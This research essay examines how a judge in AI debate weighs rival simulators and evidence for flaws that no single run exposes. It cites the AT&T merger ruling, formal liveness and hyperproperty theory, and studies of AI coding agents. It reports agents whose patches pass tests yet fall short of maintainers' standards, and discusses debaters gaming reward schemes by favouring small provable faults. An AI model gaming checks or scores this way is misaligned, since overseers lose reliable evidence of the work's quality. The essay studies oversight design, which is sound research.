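A court can reject a model's prediction of harm when the other side has data on similar past cases. The US government tried to stop AT&T, which distributes television channels, from buying Time Warner, which owns some. Its economist's model predicted that the merger would cost consumers an extra $286 million a year. AT&T's side presented data on similar earlier mergers in the industry, which showed no statistically significant effect on prices, and the government had no comparable analysis. The model also left out an offer by Time Warner's channel business to settle price disputes by arbitration without cutting off any distributor, and one of the government's experts accepted that including the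 offer would require a new model. The government lost, and in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc* (2019) the D.C. Circuit found no clear error in the trial judge's rejection of the model.

Ordover, Sidak and Willig (2018), in *Professor Salop and U.S. v. AT&T*, add that the trial judge found the model very sensitive to its inputs, with modest changes turning the predicted price rise into a fall. They were defending the ruling against a critic, so this is one side's account. But a model whose prediction changes sign within the range of inputs that reasonable people dispute is not enough to decide the case on its own, whichever side offers it.

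### Two simulators, one judge

A judge who faces two simulators with opposite results can borrow much of this. Choosing the simulator before either debater knows what it will predict helps most, because once the results are in, each side has a reason to defend whichever model suits it. US federal judges already screen expert evidence so that juries hear only testimony the judge considers reliable, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes. In a debate, the judge or the neutral party could similarly approve a simulator for a stated purpose.

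The debaters then have to hand over more than the five parts of a counterexample to code. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) includes a reporting checklist that covers every input and its distribution, the model's boundaries, the starting conditions, the run length, the software version, and the assumptions made where data were missing. For the clinic, reporting the starting conditions would have raised the question of whether the waiting room is empty in the morning.

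The neutral party then tests the simulator on past cases, feeding in last March's arrivals and comparing the simulated waits with the recorded ones. If a debater has used March to set the doctor's speed, the test has to use April instead, for the same reason that the tyre marks proved nothing. The test should also resemble the disputed case. For simulated people, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes running a simulator through experiments whose results in people have held up in later studies. That can expose a bad simulator, but a good score doesn't show that the simulator will predict how this clinic's patients respond to a message nobody has sent before.

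If neither simulator has been ruled out, the judge can ask whether the failure persists across the plausible range of the disputed assumptions. Let Θ be the set of settings that the evidence leaves open, and let W(θ) be the mean visit length under setting θ. If W(θ) is above 30 minutes for every θ in Θ, the plan fails whichever side is right about those assumptions. If it is below 30 minutes for every θ in Θ, the challenger's failing run came from an implausible setting. Otherwise the verdict depends on θ, and it helps to ask which measurement would shrink Θ the most.

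For the clinic, Θ might run from 10 to 12 patients an hour, with random arrivals and consultation lengths anywhere from equal to random. The mean visit then ranges from 12.5 to 60 minutes, so the judge should order the stopwatch timings. Suppose they show that the doctor can see between 9.6 and 10.4 patients an hour. With equal consultation lengths and 10.4 patients an hour, the long-run mean visit is still a little over 24 minutes, so the failure no longer holds across the whole range. The debaters now have to argue about how much consultation lengths vary, which the same timings will show.

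Either side can game the rule through the choice of Θ. A defender will want to include a doctor who sees 14 patients an hour, so that the plan always succeeds in some setting, and a challenger will want to leave out appointments. A judge can require a recorded observation for each end of the range, such as the fastest month in the clinic's files. This is harder for simulated people, because the disputed assumption may be the entire way a model represents patients' behavior, and nobody can list the alternatives.

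Sometimes nobody can take the measurement in time, and the judge has to decide while the range still includes values on both sides of the threshold. The debaters should agree beforehand who loses if that happens. In the AT&T case, the law put the burden of persuasion on the government throughout, so a model that might have been right wasn't enough to stop the merger. For the clinic, it seems fairer to put the burden on the defender, who promised a visit of under 30 minutes and can time the doctor before the clinic opens.

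## Which global flaws leave no executable trace?

Some global flaws violate a precise claim about endless runs, or about many runs taken together. One finite run can't refute such a claim, but a debater can often submit other machine-checkable evidence. Other flaws, such as a tangled design or a plan with the wrong goal, have no agreed expected result for a run to violate. Debaters have to argue for these flaws without a demonstration, and a debate that rewards demonstrations may push them towards smaller faults that they can prove. The evidence below comes from theory, code review and benchmarks, because nobody seems to have tested these questions in a debate.

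### Claims about what must eventually happen

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, the sequence repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible executions belong to the set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If an execution violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, "no order is ever charged twice" is a safety property, and a recording that ends with the second charge is enough to refute it.

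A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, as in "every order is eventually confirmed or cancelled." Formally, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property. If a challenger records an order that has been pending for three weeks, the defender can reply that the shop may still confirm it.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "each order results in exactly one charge" combines "at most one charge" with "eventually at least one". The shop's specification contains only the "at most one" half, so a checkout service that never charged anyone would satisfy it. A judge who is told that no run has broken a claim should therefore ask whether a useless artifact would also pass.

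Lamport's *Liveness* gives an example of what a challenger can submit when an unfinished run isn't enough. Several processes share a lock, and each process that asks for it should eventually get it. A model checker finds an execution in which one process waits forever while others keep taking and releasing the lock. The challenger submits a finite trace that ends in a state that occurred earlier, so the system can repeat the steps in between forever. A program can confirm that each step is allowed and that the waiting process never gets the lock inside the loop.

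The defender may answer that the loop is unrealistic. Lamport distinguishes two assumptions about which steps a system must eventually take. Weak fairness requires a step if it stays possible without interruption. Strong fairness also requires a step if it becomes possible again and again, even with interruptions. The lock can leave a process waiting forever under weak fairness but not under strong fairness. The debaters then only have to settle which assumption fits the real machine.

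Real systems seldom return to the same state, because clocks and order numbers keep advancing, so loops like this usually come from a model. For the shop, it's often easier to add a deadline. Lamport points out that "this happens within a billion years" is a safety property, since a finite recording can refute it. "Every order is confirmed or cancelled within 24 hours" is also a safety property, and a simulator that controls the clock can simulate the 24 hours in seconds. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and an order confirmed after 25 hours counts as a failure even though the original claim allowed it.

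### Claims about several runs at once

Suppose the shop promises that a stranger can't use the checkout page to find out whether an email address belongs to a customer. A challenger enters one address, and the page shows "thank you" after 0.9 seconds. Another address gets the same message after 0.3 seconds. Neither run shows anything wrong on its own, but if the delay depends on whether the address belongs to a customer, the two runs together reveal that information.

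Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of a system's runs. Secrecy is one, because whether a run is acceptable depends on the other runs. For some of these conditions, which they call k-safety, a fixed number k of finite runs is always enough to show a violation. If the page's timing depends only on its inputs, the shop's promise is a case with k = 2. The challenger submits a pair of runs, which should look the same to a stranger. The earlier comparison between a fast and a slow payment reply has the same form.

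A neutral party can turn such a claim into an ordinary safety claim by running two copies of the system side by side and checking a condition on the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for every k-safety condition, using k copies. According to the abstract of Schneider's talk *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, the same idea lets engineers use existing TLA tools to check secrecy in high-level designs of industrial systems. The search is larger, though, because two copies of a model with a million states can have up to a trillion combined states.

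Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of runs can refute certain other secrecy claims, because a larger set could always make them true. Suppose the shop adds random delays and promises only that any delay a stranger sees could come from either a known or an unknown address. If a challenger tries known addresses 1,000 times and never sees a delay of 0.3 seconds, the promise may still hold, because the next attempt could take 0.3 seconds. The challenger must argue from the code that produces the delays, or the two sides must replace the promise with one about probabilities, which a large sample can test.

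A clean check of a design is also weaker evidence of secrecy than of safety. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a design that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design keeps the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the design allows, but it reveals the secret. By contrast, if a design satisfies "no order is ever charged twice", so does every program that does only what the design allows. A defender who shows a clean check of a design has therefore not shown that the finished shop keeps secrets, unless the secrecy condition is a k-safety property.

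If the shop promises a mean response time under 1 second across all runs, no finite collection of slow orders can refute the promise, because enough fast ones could bring the mean down. The usual evidence is a random sample of recorded traffic. If 400 sampled orders take 1.3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1 seconds, so the true mean is probably between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds. That is strong evidence against the promise if the recorded traffic is typical.

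### Code that works but is hard to maintain

Suppose the shop's checkout, refund and subscription services each have their own copy of the code that resends payment requests. Next year the payment provider changes its time limit, and a developer updates only two of the copies. No test fails on today's code, because all three copies currently work as they should. Duplicated logic, tangled architecture, needless complexity and poor readability all make later changes harder or riskier, and specifications rarely mention them.

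METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has twice compared test results with reviewers' opinions. In one comparison, *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

Four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other problems such as brittle or verbose code. One was missing part of the core functionality. METR estimated that the four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time the original developers spent on such tasks. Tools can detect formatting errors and code that no test runs, so automatic checks would miss only some of these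 problems.

In METR (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

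Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which a better test could have shown. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The rejection rate for current agents may well be lower, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human developer would.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had previously accepted, so a neutral party can't record "a good maintainer would refuse this" as true or false. A debate could instead treat it as a judgment query and have the debaters dispute what share of raters would refuse the patch.

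### Errors that run through the whole artifact

Some checks miss an error because all parts of the artifact agree. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this with 74 small reports of scientific calculations, each with its program, a log of the run and a file of results. In 49, the introduced error made these parts disagree. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results and the report. Automatic checks that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent reports and none of the 25 consistent ones.

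A model that read the same material flagged 23 of the 25 flawed reports and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. In one case it worked out from the code that a quantity reported as 1000 should be 1. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 reports meant to be correct. Eight of those objections identified real defects that Dong had not intended, and four were wrong.

These errors do leave an executable trace, because rerunning the program gives a different number from the one in the report. The automatic checks missed the consistent errors because they only compared documents with one another. Dong also tried rerunning the program, which missed four faults that changed a near-zero result by too little for the comparison to detect. Rerunning doesn't help when the program itself calculates the wrong thing, since the log, the report and the rerun then all agree. Finding that kind of error requires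 someone who knows what the program should have calculated.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In another of Dong's experiments, model auditors read 110 short Python programs that had passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. The auditors came from three model families and together read each program 20 times. They flagged 53 programs at least once and never flagged the other 57. Two models later judged that the task descriptions for 44 of those 57 did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required.

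This figure has several weaknesses. Dong added the rating after seeing the results, one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study, and no person checked the ratings. Another model, which answered a slightly different question, put 38 of the 57 in the same group. Auditors can still notice a fault when the description is vague. After 40 readings by six families, they had flagged 43 of the 68 programs whose descriptions both raters considered open.

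Such gaps are common because people write task descriptions for colleagues who can ask questions. OpenAI notes that in open-source projects the problem description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match. A challenger's failing test may therefore rest on a requirement that one developer had in mind but never wrote down.

When Dong had a model supply the missing requirement for 32 of the missed programs, the rule it added contradicted the hidden tests in 23 cases. The model saw the failing inputs, but not the expected results, and added one rule to each task description. With these rules, auditors described the fault correctly in 9 cases, compared with none when they had the original descriptions, with or without filler text of the same length. The nine cases came from only five problems, so the improvement could be chance. If a judge let either debater fill a gap in the specification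 this way, the judge would often enforce a rule that nobody wanted.

A plan can be wrong in the same way. The clinic described earlier could keep its promise of a mean visit under 30 minutes by limiting consultations to 4 minutes on average. The doctor could then see 15 patients an hour, and the queueing formula gives a mean visit of 10 minutes. The plan would keep its promise in every simulation, while many patients went home with half their problems untreated. The challenger would object that the clinic exists to treat people. A run can make this objection more concrete, for example by estimating how many patients would have to come back, but the judge still has to decide how much quick visits matter compared with thorough ones.

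### Can a run show that code is hard to change?

Researchers have tried to measure maintainability by scoring the code itself or by making later changes to it and recording what happens.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, score code that agents extend again and again. Each of 36 problems has between 3 and 8 stages, and at each stage the agent has to build on its own earlier code. One of the scores, called erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Each function f has a mass,

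mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code, and the main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

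Studies of existing projects suggest the same. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports a 25% increase in code complexity in open-source projects that use the AI code editor Cursor, and describes it as a "comprehension tax" that remains even when the code works. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites research that found 63% more code smells (patterns that often signal trouble) in AI-generated code than in human code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks whether problems introduced by 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects persisted, but leaves architectural problems, the ones most likely to be global, for future work.

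A debater could submit an erosion score, and a neutral party could recompute it in seconds. But the score is only weakly linked to real harm. A program consisting of one function with a complexity of 19 has an erosion of 100%. Splitting it into two functions with a complexity of 10 each lowers its erosion to 0%, even if nobody can understand either half without reading the other. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Jarmak warns more generally that a substitute measure can keep rising after real quality has peaked. A debater who wins by the score has an incentive to find tricks like splitting functions.

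The direct approach is to make a later change and see how it goes. In SlopCodeBench, the cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, but the programs were also growing, so the rise may have little to do with their quality. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so apart from chance, any difference in results should come from the starting code.

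The table shows how often the agents completed a later change and left all earlier tests passing.

| Later changes | Number | From the developers' code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agents did 14 percentage points worse when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code, but almost all of the loss came from faults that earlier tests could detect. When the agents' code passed those tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. After removing a few tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or that they couldn't check, Pan and colleagues could statistically rule out an average disadvantage of more than half a percentage point.

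This is good evidence that failing tests matter more than ugly code over two or three changes, but much weaker evidence about a large system after several years. The typical project had about 1,700 lines of code, and the typical change affected 17 lines in one file. The sequences in which agents passed every earlier test were probably also the easier ones. The code was always inherited by an agent, and agents may cope with tangled code better than people do. This difference matters even if agents do all the maintenance, because people or weaker models still have to read the code to oversee it.

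Results in individual cases are also mixed. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, an agent had to make a scheduling tool work with a newer version of Python. The developers defined the affected names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task touched. The same agent later completed another task when starting from the developers' code but failed it when starting from its own.

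A debater could use this design to produce evidence about one codebase. The neutral party would take a list of likely changes from the project's own plans, and a fixed agent would attempt each one several times on the disputed code and on a rival version that passes the same tests. The debaters must not choose the changes, because a challenger would pick one that the rival version was built for. For the shop, a planned change to the payment provider's time limit would show whether the agent updates all three copies of the resending code.

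For success rates near 50%, the neutral party would need roughly 1,250 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the 5.6-point gap that Pan and colleagues found in completing the new task alone, but only about 40 for a 30-point gap. Someone also has to write a rival version, and the method covers only changes that someone has foreseen.

### Will debaters prefer the small fault they can prove?

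Suppose a challenger has found two flaws in the shop's software. The receipt page rounds the tax wrongly on one order in 5,000, which the challenger can show by running the code. The checkout, refund and subscription services also all write directly to one shared payments table, so a change to the table could break all three. The challenger can only argue that this design is dangerous. If every successful challenge earns the same reward, the challenger will raise the rounding error, although the shared table may eventually cost the shop a hundred times as much.

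This bias could grow with training. If challengers win mostly by showing runs, they learn to look for faults that a run can show and get little practice at explaining why a design is bad. Agents in PROBE already reported more local faults and fewer environment and timing faults than maintainers fix. Judges may add to the bias, since a few solid facts led weak judges to neglect better arguments in the earlier experiment with limited questions.

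How much harm this does depends on the question under debate. If the debaters disagree about whether any order is charged twice, the judge can ignore a rounding error. If they disagree about whether a codebase is ready for release, almost any fault is relevant, and a small provable one can distract the judge from a larger one. The results from Pan and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because most of the damage they measured came from faults that tests could show. But their sequences of changes were short and would hardly reveal the damage done by a bad architecture.

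One remedy is to give separate verdicts, as Dong's auditing system does. It labels a finding "verified" if a program produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if it comes from a model's reading. A verified failure blocks the work regardless of the model's judgment. A serious raised objection either blocks the work or goes to a person, depending on the project's settings. Keeping both kinds of finding can catch more faults. In Dong's study of scientific data, an automatic validator flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and a model flagged 65, but together they flagged 112.

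In a debate, the judge could first decide which claims the runs have refuted, then whether the artifact is fit for its purpose. The challenger would earn a separate reward for each verdict, so proving a rounding error wouldn't use up the reward for finding the shared table. But a judge with no run to look at may assess fitness badly.

Another remedy is to weight each objection by its importance, but the result depends on how the weighting is done. The table's figures for the shop are invented. In the last column, the challenger loses as much for a failed objection as it gains for a successful one.

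| Objection | Chance of convincing the judge | Importance | Average reward if every win counts the same | Average reward weighted by importance | Average reward with equal losses for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding error, shown by a run | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shared table, argued in words | 60% | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 20 |
| Baseless alarm, argued in words | 2% | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | −96 |

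With equal rewards, the challenger chooses the rounding error. Weights alone make the shared table the best choice, but they also make a baseless alarm more attractive than a proven small fault. Penalizing failed objections removes that incentive. The scheme still fails if baseless alarms often convince the judge. The debaters also can't set the weights themselves, because the challenger would exaggerate flaws and the defender would downplay them. Estimated repair time, which METR used for patches, might serve as a common unit if a third party makes the estimates.

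The judge also has to keep hearing arguments that can't be tested by running code. TestJack's rule that a problem cannot count as serious without a failing test makes sense for checking whether a program meets its written requirements, but in a debate about architecture it would build a bias toward testable flaws into the rules. Admitting more objections can also let in more false ones. In Dong's code study, 20 readings by three families of auditors flagged 48.2% of the defective programs, but also 36.0% of those that had passed the hidden tests.

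A challenger can reduce that disadvantage by using runs to support the factual parts of an argument. For the shared table, a tool could list every place where the three services write to it. The neutral party could then rename one column in a test copy and record which services stop working. The defender might answer that the shop never plans to change the table, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe that. Nobody seems to have compared these rules in an actual debate, so it isn't clear how much any of them would reduce the bias.
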